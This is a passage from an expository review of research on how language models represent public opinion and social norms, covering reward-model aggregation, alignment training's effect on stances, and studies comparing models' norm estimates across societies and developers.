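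Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the ratings but isn't in the data, such as the rater's values. They prove that fitting one reward model to such ratings implicitly combines them by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it.

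For example, suppose 100 raters compare three replies to a question about phone calls on trains. Fifty-five rank the replies, from best to worst, "acceptable", "it depends", "unacceptable". The other 45 rank them "it depends", "unacceptable", "acceptable".

| Reply | Raters who rank it first | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 55 | 110 |
| It depends | 45 | 145 |
| Unacceptable | 0 | 45 |

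Most raters prefer "acceptable" to either alternative, but nobody ranks "it depends" last. So if the raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward for "it depends" is about 0.53 higher than for "acceptable". With β = 0.1, a model that started by giving each of the three replies equally often would end up saying "it depends" more than 99% of the time.

The Borda count is a reasonable way to choose one compromise, and a chatbot's users may want a cautious reply that few people object to. But it reflects people's views badly, since the winning answer was the first choice of only a minority and the majority's answer has almost disappeared. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number. The developer could then at least see where raters disagree, but would still have to decide what the model should say.

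Better reward models would not solve the whole problem. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trace a separate bias to the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", a minority's preferences almost disappear from the model's output. The same bias explains the 92/8 example, in which the reward model correctly predicted a 55/45 split and the optimisation then exaggerated it.

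Their remedy is to replace the penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over different replies. In the simplest version, the new probability is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. For two replies this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model would split 55/45. This split matches the raters' choices between the replies. It would match the public's views only if the raters resembled the public and chose the replies they agreed with.

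Written rules reduce the influence of individual raters. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of replies according to written principles, and its choices are used to train the reward model. These choices mostly reflect the judgments of the people who wrote the principles, along with what the judging model learned about applying them. Optimisation can still amplify a slight but consistent tendency in the judging model.

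### Comparing base and aligned models

In the best-known early comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They measured the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to each answer option, and compared these probabilities with the survey responses.

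Most of the questions have ordered answers, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". They therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with *N* options, the score was

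$$1 - \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

where *P* is the public's distribution, *Q* is the model's, and 1 is a perfect match.

None of the models represented the US public well. All 60 demographic groups in the study, including Democrats and people over 65, were closer to the overall public than any model was. The newer OpenAI models, trained on human feedback, did worse than the base models and moved towards the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them, text-davinci-003, put Joe Biden's approval at more than 99%. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group only modestly improved its match with that group's views.

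These results fit the reward formula, but base models have an advantage on this measure that doesn't depend on knowing what people think. Suppose the public splits 30/30/25/15 over four ordered options. A model that ignores the question and gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.92, while one that always picks the first option scores 0.58. Uncertainty therefore raises a model's score on questions that divide the public, whatever the reason for that uncertainty.

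Base models can also choose survey answers by their position rather than their content. Three newer base models tested by Liu and colleagues picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and the researchers refused to interpret this as an opinion. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, so a simple preference for the first option is unlikely to explain their results, but this check doesn't rule out the advantage of being vague.

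Lyman and colleagues tested six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI, each in a base and an aligned version. The models had to continue first-person statements instead of answering multiple-choice questions. A typical prompt described a Republican who dislikes Democrats and is asked for an opinion of them, and the model wrote the reply. The prompts covered 450 combinations of speaker, attitude and target group, including some harmless ones about people's favourite colours.

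Given identical text, the base models moralised in about 1% of their continuations and the aligned models in about 40%. Some of this gap came from format, because an aligned model treats the text as a user's message and replies as an assistant. The researchers therefore also told the aligned models to complete the sentence without editorialising. Even then, only about 9% of their continuations said anything negative about the target group, compared with about a third for the base models. A third of the prompts had specified dislike, so the base models' rate was close to the rate in the prompts.

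The effect depended heavily on the subject. Aligned models were almost as likely as base models to express opinions about political parties, but much less likely to express them about people who like a particular colour. They were slightly more likely to give an opinion about cargo shorts.

In a second study, Lyman and colleagues compared the models' answers with those from an earlier survey, which had asked Americans for four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. The researchers gave the models the age, gender, party and other traits of 1,322 respondents and asked for the same lists. They dropped both versions of one model that couldn't do the task.

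The aligned models used fewer words about group identities, such as race or religion, than the base models did, which brought them closer to the human answers. They also used more positive and fewer negative words, but overshot and became more positive than people were. Their lists were also less extreme, which took them further from the human lists. Both the survey respondents and the base models described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, but this difference mostly disappeared in the aligned models.

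Anyone who wants a fair-minded assistant would consider that last change an improvement, but it removes a real finding for researchers studying what Americans think of the two parties. The study does not support a general rule that base models reflect people's views better, but it does suggest that alignment training distorts some things predictably, hostility most of all.

### Which stage fixes a model's stances

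Researchers disagree about whether a model's stances come mainly from pretraining or from alignment training. In support of pretraining, Ceron and colleagues found that the stances of OLMo 3's base model already correlated with its pretraining text across eight policy issues, and that fine-tuning changed the correlation only slightly. Bhatia and colleagues instead conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances and that later training on ratings rarely changes them.

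To test the later stage, Bhatia and colleagues trained their fine-tuned models on two widely used sets of ratings, using three methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate reward model and the penalty described above; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no reward model; and SimPO. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which seems too strong. On climate change, for example, support rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 points under SimPO. Views on other topics changed less, but a 27-point shift would be very large in an opinion poll.

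They attribute the generally smaller changes to the content of the ratings. The replies rated better and worse in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style or length, so neither stance gains much of a reward advantage. In the formula, an advantage of zero leaves a 60/40 split unchanged.

The researchers then built 9,453 pairs of replies, with one reply supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supporting reply was always the preferred one, DPO raised a Llama model's support for positions on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. In theory, PPO and DPO should reach the same result, so the gap between them shows how far real training can differ from the formula. Weakening PPO's penalty allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts.

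Liu and colleagues also varied the order of the stages. If a share *s* of the pairs favours one view, the ideal result of DPO is to multiply the odds of that view by

$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the value the researchers used, a 60/40 majority among the pairs would multiply the odds of the majority view by about 58 and turn an even split into 98/2. They measured exaggeration as the share of questions on which a model sided with a group, minus that group's share of the data. On questions that the training covered, fine-tuning followed by DPO exaggerated the majority by 14 to 18 points on average, out of a possible 25. On other questions, the models usually leaned toward the majority less than the data did.

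Fine-tuning alone produced nearly as much exaggeration as DPO, so ratings aren't its only source. Adding a third stage after DPO produced the weakest exaggeration, 0 to 8 points. In this stage, the model generated several answers and received a reward when they matched a sampled opinion. The researchers suggest that DPO had left the model too sure of its answers for this stage to change it much.

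The early stages also affected how easily later training could undo a leaning. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset brought even a strongly partisan model back to the middle. DPO on balanced pairs left such a model close to where it started. Some models that had gone through several stages never returned to the middle, whatever mix of opinions was used in the last stage.

These findings conflict less than they appear to in the summaries, because the studies measured different things. Ceron and colleagues measured a pattern across issues, such as whether a model supports environmental protection more strongly than restrictions on migration. That pattern, measured as a correlation, doesn't change if every stance shifts by the same amount. Bhatia and colleagues measured how often a model supports, opposes or stays neutral on a topic. Fine-tuning could therefore make a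 model much more neutral on everything without changing which issues it supports more strongly than others.

Neither study isolates the effect of pretraining. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leans politically in much the same direction as its pretraining data, so it was unlikely to change the model's direction. Bhatia and colleagues leave pretraining to future work. The experiments by Liu and colleagues give clearer evidence that pretraining doesn't make stances hard to change. From a single Llama base model, fine-tuning produced versions that sided with Democrats on anywhere from 0% to 99% of the questions where the parties differed and the model took a side.

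Most plausibly, pretraining supplies the views and a default pattern among them, and fine-tuning largely determines which views the model states and how often it states any. Ratings can then change the model's answers considerably, but only where the ratings differ between views. These effects probably vary between model families. Skobelev and colleagues cite research by Karouzos and colleagues in which some models lost most of their variety during fine-tuning and others during DPO.

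### Departing from public opinion on purpose

Some of the mismatch between models and the public is intentional. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers not to aim to match US opinion, and companies publish rules that set different goals for their models.

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, a model should take an objective point of view by default. On topics with several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones fairly and explain how much support each has. On moral questions, it should generally give relevant context, such as laws, social norms and cultural differences, without taking a side. The exception is clear violations of fundamental human rights, which the model should call wrong.

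Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people with very different beliefs. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Claude may decline to share a view even when asked. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

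Both sets of rules are closer to Overton pluralism, which presents the range of reasonable views, than to matching the share of people who hold each view. A model that follows them will score poorly on a test such as OpinionQA if it declines to choose an option or picks a neutral one that few people choose. The low score would be a sign that the rules were working, and would not show how well the model could estimate public opinion.

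Deciding which questions are contested is harder. In some countries, most people consider it settled whether homosexuality is acceptable, while in others the question is divisive. A model that treats it as settled everywhere sides with the first group of countries, but treating it as open everywhere will offend many users. The rules leave such cases largely to the model's judgment, which depends on the examples and ratings used to train it. Neutrality is also an unusual position, since most people who answer a survey pick a side.

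### Training a model to match human proportions

Developers could instead train a model to reproduce the public's split of opinion. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model that had already gone through alignment training. The method uses the pretraining loss but replaces the frequencies in text with the share of survey respondents who gave each answer.

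Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions in OpinionQA and kept 15% for a final test. The average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to questions the model hadn't seen. Calibrating the original model by flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount reduced the distance to 0.17. About half of the improvement may therefore have come from making the model less confident, and the rest from learning something about which answers people give.

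The test questions came from the same surveys as the training questions, and Pew often asks about a subject, such as guns, in more than one survey. The result therefore shows that a model can handle new questions on familiar topics. When Jo tested other topics, success depended on how closely they were related to the training topic. Training on questions about politics, for instance, is more likely to help with questions about trust in institutions than with an unrelated subject.

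Matching people's answers was much harder without a list of options. Jo also used questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. Before training, none of the model's answers matched a human one on about 30% of the questions. Training reduced this to 20% on new questions. The share of answers that would have to change for the model to match the respondents fell by only 7 points, to 67%. People mostly bring up social norms with a chatbot without giving it options to choose from, so the multiple-choice results probably overstate how well the method would work in conversation.

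Skobelev and colleagues tested larger models and measured variety directly. They fine-tuned four aligned models on individual answers from three large surveys and calculated the chance that two answers to the same question would match. For a public that splits 60/40, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. For a model that splits 92/8, it is about 0.85, or 1.6 times the public's. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1.

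A model can have the right amount of variety in its answers but the wrong views. If the public splits 60/40 on a question and the model splits 40/60, two random answers from the model are as likely to agree as two from the public. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model that closely matches the public's distribution must also have about the right variety, because the gap between these two chances is at most $\sqrt{KL(P\,\|\,Q)}$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions.

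Their results show that further training can reverse a tendency left by alignment training, and that fine-tuning does not have to make a model repetitive. The exaggeration that Liu and colleagues found may therefore be due in large part to their small training sets.

Training a model to match one distribution can damage its other abilities. Jo's models remained coherent on unrelated tasks, but the one trained on *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively. Jo concludes that the side effects of this kind of training are unpredictable, at least in a model of this size.

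## How accurately models estimate a society's norms

A model that stays neutral when a user asks for its opinion may still be able to identify what most people think. Models have been good at estimating average ratings within one country but much worse at estimating how countries differ.

### Predicting Americans' average ratings

Strimling and colleagues combined 37 everyday behaviours, from drinking water to fighting, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a job interview and a family dinner, to make 555 scenarios. Their online survey in January 2023 also had 555 participants, who each rated 50 scenarios. The survey aimed for a balance of gender, age, politics and education.

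The researchers explained in the prompt that asked for Americans' average rating that "writing on a bus", for instance, meant writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. They asked about each scenario five times and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in August.

The models' estimates followed the human averages closely. Measured by R², they accounted for between 82% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 91% (GPT-5) of the variation in those averages. The researchers also calculated how far each model's estimates and each participant's own ratings were from the averages.

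| Model | Average error (points on the 0–9 scale) | Participants whose ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-5 had a higher R² than GPT-4.5 (0.91 against 0.89) but a larger average error. This is possible because R² is unaffected by errors that are the same for every scenario. A model whose estimates were all one point too high would have a perfect R² of 1 and an average error of one point. A high R² is also easier to reach when the scenarios differ a lot, and this set includes clear cases such as fighting at a job interview.

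### Why the comparison with people flatters the models

GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 participants, but the participants were giving their own ratings, not predicting the average. If three people rate chewing gum in class at 1, 4 and 7, the average is 4 and two of them are off by three points, even if all three would have guessed the average correctly. The comparison therefore counts people's disagreement as error, which a model can avoid by predicting the average.

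Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but defend the comparison by arguing that raters mostly report the common standard. That may be partly true, but people can also know the standard and disagree with it. The models also had a smaller advantage because they could answer in decimals. This made little difference, since GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants when its estimates were rounded to whole numbers.

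A fair comparison would ask people to predict the average rating too, which the researchers suggest for future work. People would probably do better at that than their own ratings imply, though not perfectly, since the landlords in the 1972 study badly misjudged what other landlords would accept. Until someone makes that comparison on these scenarios, the result shows that models predict average American ratings closely, but not that they do so better than nearly every American could.

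One explanation for this accuracy is that a model combines the knowledge of the many people who wrote its training text. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes this view, which treats a model as a distilled form of crowdsourcing. If this is right, models should be best at estimating averages, because the peculiarities of individual writers tend to cancel out, though errors that many writers share would remain.

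### Errors that several models share

The largest errors were substantial. The table shows six of GPT-4.5's ten worst estimates and how the other models did on the same scenarios. A minus sign means the model underestimated how appropriate people found the behaviour.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
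| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | +2.44 | +2.51 | −3.69 | +3.06 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

All four models overestimated how appropriate people find kissing at the movies and underestimated how appropriate they find mumbling there. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books make kissing in cinemas seem more acceptable than people find it. They also suggest that people generally disapprove of mumbling, but that it may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Another error involved reading in church, which people may have understood as reading hymns and scripture, while three of the models interpreted it as private reading during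 a service. If so, the error was more about the meaning of the phrase than about the norm. The researchers describe all these explanations as speculative.

Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The full set is needed to show how often models err together, because the six scenarios were chosen for their large errors. Some of the correlation comes from the survey, because sampling error in people's average shifts every model's measured error in the same direction. This sampling error was typically about 0.32 points and, by a rough calculation, explains only about 0.1 of the correlation. The rest suggests that the models share mistakes, which averaging their answers would not remove.

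### Early tests of differences between countries

In *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards*, researchers at Utrecht University tested whether language models can estimate how moral norms vary between countries. They used five models that were very small even for 2024, including GPT-2 and a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters. They compared the probability each model assigned to a statement such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" with that of the same statement with "never" in place of "always". They then compared the results with surveys on moral issues, one of which covered 19 issues in 55 countries.

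The models' scores varied much less between countries than the survey's. The average variance was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. The models also failed to identify the issues on which countries differ most, which in the survey were sex before marriage and homosexuality. BLOOM and Qwen each placed one of these two among the three issues with the most agreement. When asked whether two countries' judgments on an issue were similar or different, the models were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

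The size of the gap is uncertain because a difference in log probabilities isn't an answer on a survey scale. The researchers also replaced missing answers with zero on a scale that started at 1, so countries where many people declined to answer would look stricter than they were. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports the same models and figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. They show that small, early models understated the differences between cultures, but not whether larger ones would.

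### Four newer models and 90 societies

The 2025 survey of everyday norms by Eriksson and colleagues made a much better test possible. Its 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations, and people in 90 societies rated them on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5. For *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked GPT-5 to estimate each scenario's average rating in each society. They then preregistered two predictions and repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

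They measured two things for each scenario. One was the size of the differences between societies:

$$k = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies}}{\text{standard deviation of the survey averages across societies}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much across societies as the survey averages do, and a lower ratio means the model compresses the differences. The other measure was the correlation, across societies, between the model's estimates and the survey averages. It shows whether the model gives higher estimates for societies that are more accepting of a behaviour, whatever the size of the differences.

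| Model | Spread ratio between societies | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, and they were poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. Correcting for it raised the ratio of estimated to measured spread only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations between them to between 0.26 and 0.40.

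The last column of the table shows the correlation across the 150 scenarios within each society, averaged over the 90 societies. It is high for every model, in line with the American results.

### How a model can get each society right and the differences wrong

The high and low correlations are compatible because societies mostly agree. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* emphasises how much cultures have in common and describes the variations as subtle. Talking at a party is more acceptable than arguing in a library almost everywhere. A model that has learned this general ranking will do well for any society, even if it ignores which society the question names.

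The following invented figures show how this works for two societies, A and B.

| Scenario | Survey, A | Survey, B | Model, A | Model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking at a party | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Kissing in a park | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Arguing in a library | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

Within each society, the model's estimates correlate almost perfectly with the survey, and none is off by more than 0.4 points. But the model is poor at estimating differences between societies. The survey puts society A above society B by 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4 points, while the model reverses the first difference, gives less than half of the second and misses the third. A researcher who checked only one society at a time would not see these errors and would rate the model as excellent.

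Claude Opus 4.6's estimates had the smallest average error within societies (0.68 points) but the weakest correlation across them.

The models understated the differences between societies, but they did not simply avoid extreme numbers. Within a society, they spread their ratings of different scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, exaggerating the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

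Even within societies, the models did worse than the American study suggests. GPT-5's average error was 0.87 points on a scale five points wide, or 17% of the scale, compared with 9% in the American study. On average across the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the average rating than 82% of respondents, and GPT-5.4 came closer than 46%. Across models and individual societies, this share ranged from 2% to 99%. As in the American study, these comparisons favor the models because respondents gave their own ratings.

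### Whether larger differences would be more accurate

It may seem that a developer could fix compression by stretching a model's estimates until they varied as much as the survey's. With correlations this low, that would make them worse. Suppose that a model's average for a scenario, taken over all societies, is correct. If *k* is the spread ratio and *r* the correlation across societies, the average squared error, as a multiple of the variance in the survey, is

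$$E = 1 + k^2 - 2rk$$

A model that gives every society the same rating has *k* = 0 and an error of 1. GPT-5's averages, *k* = 0.49 and *r* = 0.27, give an error of 0.98, which is barely better. The same calculation gives 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. Stretching GPT-5's estimates to *k* = 1 would raise its error to 1.46. The error is smallest when *k* equals *r*, so GPT-5's estimates would be more accurate if they differed even less between societies. These figures are rough because they use averages over 150 scenarios that vary widely.

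The weak correlation is therefore the more basic problem. A cautious forecaster who doesn't know how societies differ will keep their estimates close together, and readers may mistake this for evidence that the societies are alike. Eriksson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models lack information about particular societies, have information that the prompts failed to draw out, or convert the information badly into numbers.

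### Where the estimates were better

The correlations varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Mostly the same behaviours were easy to estimate for all four models.

The models tended to do better on behaviours that people consider vulgar. The survey had asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The more often respondents chose vulgarity over inconsiderateness or a lack of sense, the better the models identified the pattern across societies. Averaged over the models, the correlation for the 15 behaviours was 0.88. The researchers had predicted this link for the three later models, and it held in all three after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed on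 each scenario.

A possible reason is that people write about cultural differences in kissing and swearing but seldom about differences in reading a newspaper. That would be reporting bias, but nobody has checked it against the models' training text, and 15 behaviours is a small sample.

The estimates were also more accurate for more developed societies. Error correlated at −0.52 to −0.77 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, leaving aside any general tendency of a model to rate a society too high or too low. Most of this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's ratings were and how widely they ranged across scenarios. Less developed societies may therefore be harder to predict for reasons other than a shortage of text about them. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a separate study in which models overestimated the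 moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

The models were no better at estimating change over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate the ratings people would have given twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes with the actual changes since an older survey of 26 of the societies. Across 120 scenarios, assuming that every norm had become more permissive would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%. The other three models were right 46% to 52% of the time.

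### Prompts in local languages

The main test used English prompts, although people had answered the survey in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using a language in which the survey had been given in each society. The correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' estimates differed more between societies.

A wider spread in a model's answers did not always make them more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's spread ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. To test whether the prompt language itself was shifting the answers, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Compared with English prompts, the extra variation from using each country's own language matched the surveyed differences better in two models, but not in the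 other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the differences between these two countries in either English or Arabic.

The researchers tried other changes to the prompt, using a scale from 0 to 100 and asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society, but these made little difference to the main results.

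A more serious objection is that the survey doesn't represent whole societies. On average, 70% of its respondents were students, and their mean age was 28, so a model could estimate a country's norms correctly and still miss those of its students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students, its estimates correlated with the students' ratings at 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. The survey's results on belief in God and two other values also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with nationally representative surveys. The samples are good enough to make the weak correlations credible, though a representative survey of everyday norms might change the exact figures.

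### When the prompt names no society

Most people who ask a chatbot about manners don't say which country they mean. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked each model to rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society. They compared these default ratings with the same model's estimates for each of the 90 societies.

For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest match was the model's estimate for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was the estimate for Australia, followed by the United States. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest. When the researchers ranked the 90 sets of estimates by how close each was to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st, so the match isn't explained by the models treating it as a typical society.

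The default ratings, however, were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. Among the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in how closely its actual ratings matched the default, depending on the model. The default ratings therefore resemble each model's estimate of American ratings more than the actual ones. A model's unprompted view of good manners is not a reliable guide to American norms or to human norms in general.

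### Reactions to broken norms and advice in free text

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares models with people on how people respond when someone behaves inappropriately. The closed models other than Claude rated the behaviour itself similarly to people. But the models predicted more punishment and intervention than people did, and less restraint. They also predicted that compassion would decline with social distance, whereas people reported similar compassion for friends and strangers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were partial exceptions. A model could therefore correctly predict that people dislike shouting on a train but be wrong about whether anyone would object aloud.

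Rating scales also leave out the conditions and compromises that people attach to their judgments. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a Danish radio programme on which three guests discuss listeners' personal dilemmas. One man wonders whether he can ask his wife to take off the headphones she wears almost all the time, even with the family on the sofa. The researchers extracted 3,023 dilemmas and gave models only the dilemma and a request for advice, in Danish.

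One language model then listed the actions that each reply recommended or advised against, and another matched them with the panel's. The researchers calculated two scores. The first is the number of matched actions on which the model and the panel agree, divided by the total number of actions the two proposed between them. The second is the share of matched actions on which they agree. The average of the two scores ranged from 0.484 for Odin Large, a model from a Danish company, to 0.568 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-5 scored 0.521. Agreement was higher on some topics, including conflicts with neighbours and shared living.

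If a model and the panel proposed the same five actions, and each action matched only its counterpart, the first score would be 5/10 and the average at most 0.75, so these scores are not percentages of correct advice. The first score also falls when a model adds suggestions that the panel didn't make, which favours short replies. Mistral Small wrote shorter replies than the larger Mistral model, and this may explain part of Mistral Small's lead. The researchers ranked only models. They did not score a second panel of Danes, which would have shown how much agreement to expect between people.

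The panel is also an imperfect stand-in for Danish opinion, since guests on a popular programme may avoid saying anything controversial. The study did not ask the models to predict what the panel, or Danes in general, would say, so it measures how closely their ordinary advice resembles the panel's, not how well they could have predicted it.

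## How models from different developers differ

People often ask a chatbot whether something is acceptable without naming a population, so they get the model's default judgment. Eriksson and colleagues found that each model's default ratings of everyday manners resembled its estimates of the norms in a few English-speaking countries. Researchers disagree about whether models from different developers share one broad outlook with small variations or differ in important ways on contested questions.

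### Evidence of a shared outlook

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that five American and five Chinese models had almost identical priorities. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts, mostly from people asking for advice, and had two language models write possible actions for each. Every action expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, tradition or benevolence, from a standard psychological theory. The researchers arranged the actions into 15,000 four-option questions and calculated how often each model chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between every two models. Among 47 Americans who answered some of the same questions, the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

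This comparison exaggerates the contrast because each person answered about 107 questions, while most models answered all 15,000. By a rough calculation, chance made a person's percentages about twelve times as imprecise as a model's. The people's average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average, so the models were about as similar to the people's average profile as they were to one another. Their agreement may mostly reflect which kinds of action usually make good advice.

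Two models with the same profile can also disagree about particular cases. Suppose one model advises a user to put family before work in one dilemma and work before family in another, and a second model does the reverse. Their profiles match because each favors family once and work once, but they disagree about both dilemmas.

Studies that compare individual verdicts also find a lot of agreement, though less than one might expect from the 0.99 figure. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same ethical verdict 91% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of human annotators 88% to 89% of the time.

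*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested ten models from nine developers using moral foundations theory. The theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, holds that moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The models chose between pairs of acts, and the researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings. Acts related to sanctity had the lowest average rating in all ten models, and acts related to authority had the highest in eight. For any one foundation, the models' ratings differed by at most 23 points. In chess, a gap of that size means the higher-rated player is expected to win about 53% of the time instead of 50%.

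*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests models acting as agents, reports that the models share a ranking of values, with local exceptions. On one set of moral values, authority ranked first for Grok 4.20 and fifth for Gemini 3 Flash, while purity ranked fifth for Grok and second for Gemini.

### Disagreement when values conflict

The evidence for important differences comes from harder questions, which force a model to favour one reasonable value over another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 such requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. In one, a user asks for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. A language model scored the replies of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed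 significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

The larger figure is less striking than it sounds because twelve models form 66 pairs, and one unusual model is enough to create a disagreement. The researchers also designed the requests to provoke conflict, so neither figure measures how often models disagree in ordinary conversations. The direction of the differences is more informative. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency, but the models didn't divide neatly by company on social equity and justice.

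In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared 21 models from six companies with people. In an earlier study, Americans had rated how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis asked the models to rate the same scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

The models broadly agreed with people about which kinds of violation are worse. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. This pattern is typical of liberals in the United States. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, and for almost every company the larger and newer models were further from the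 human averages.

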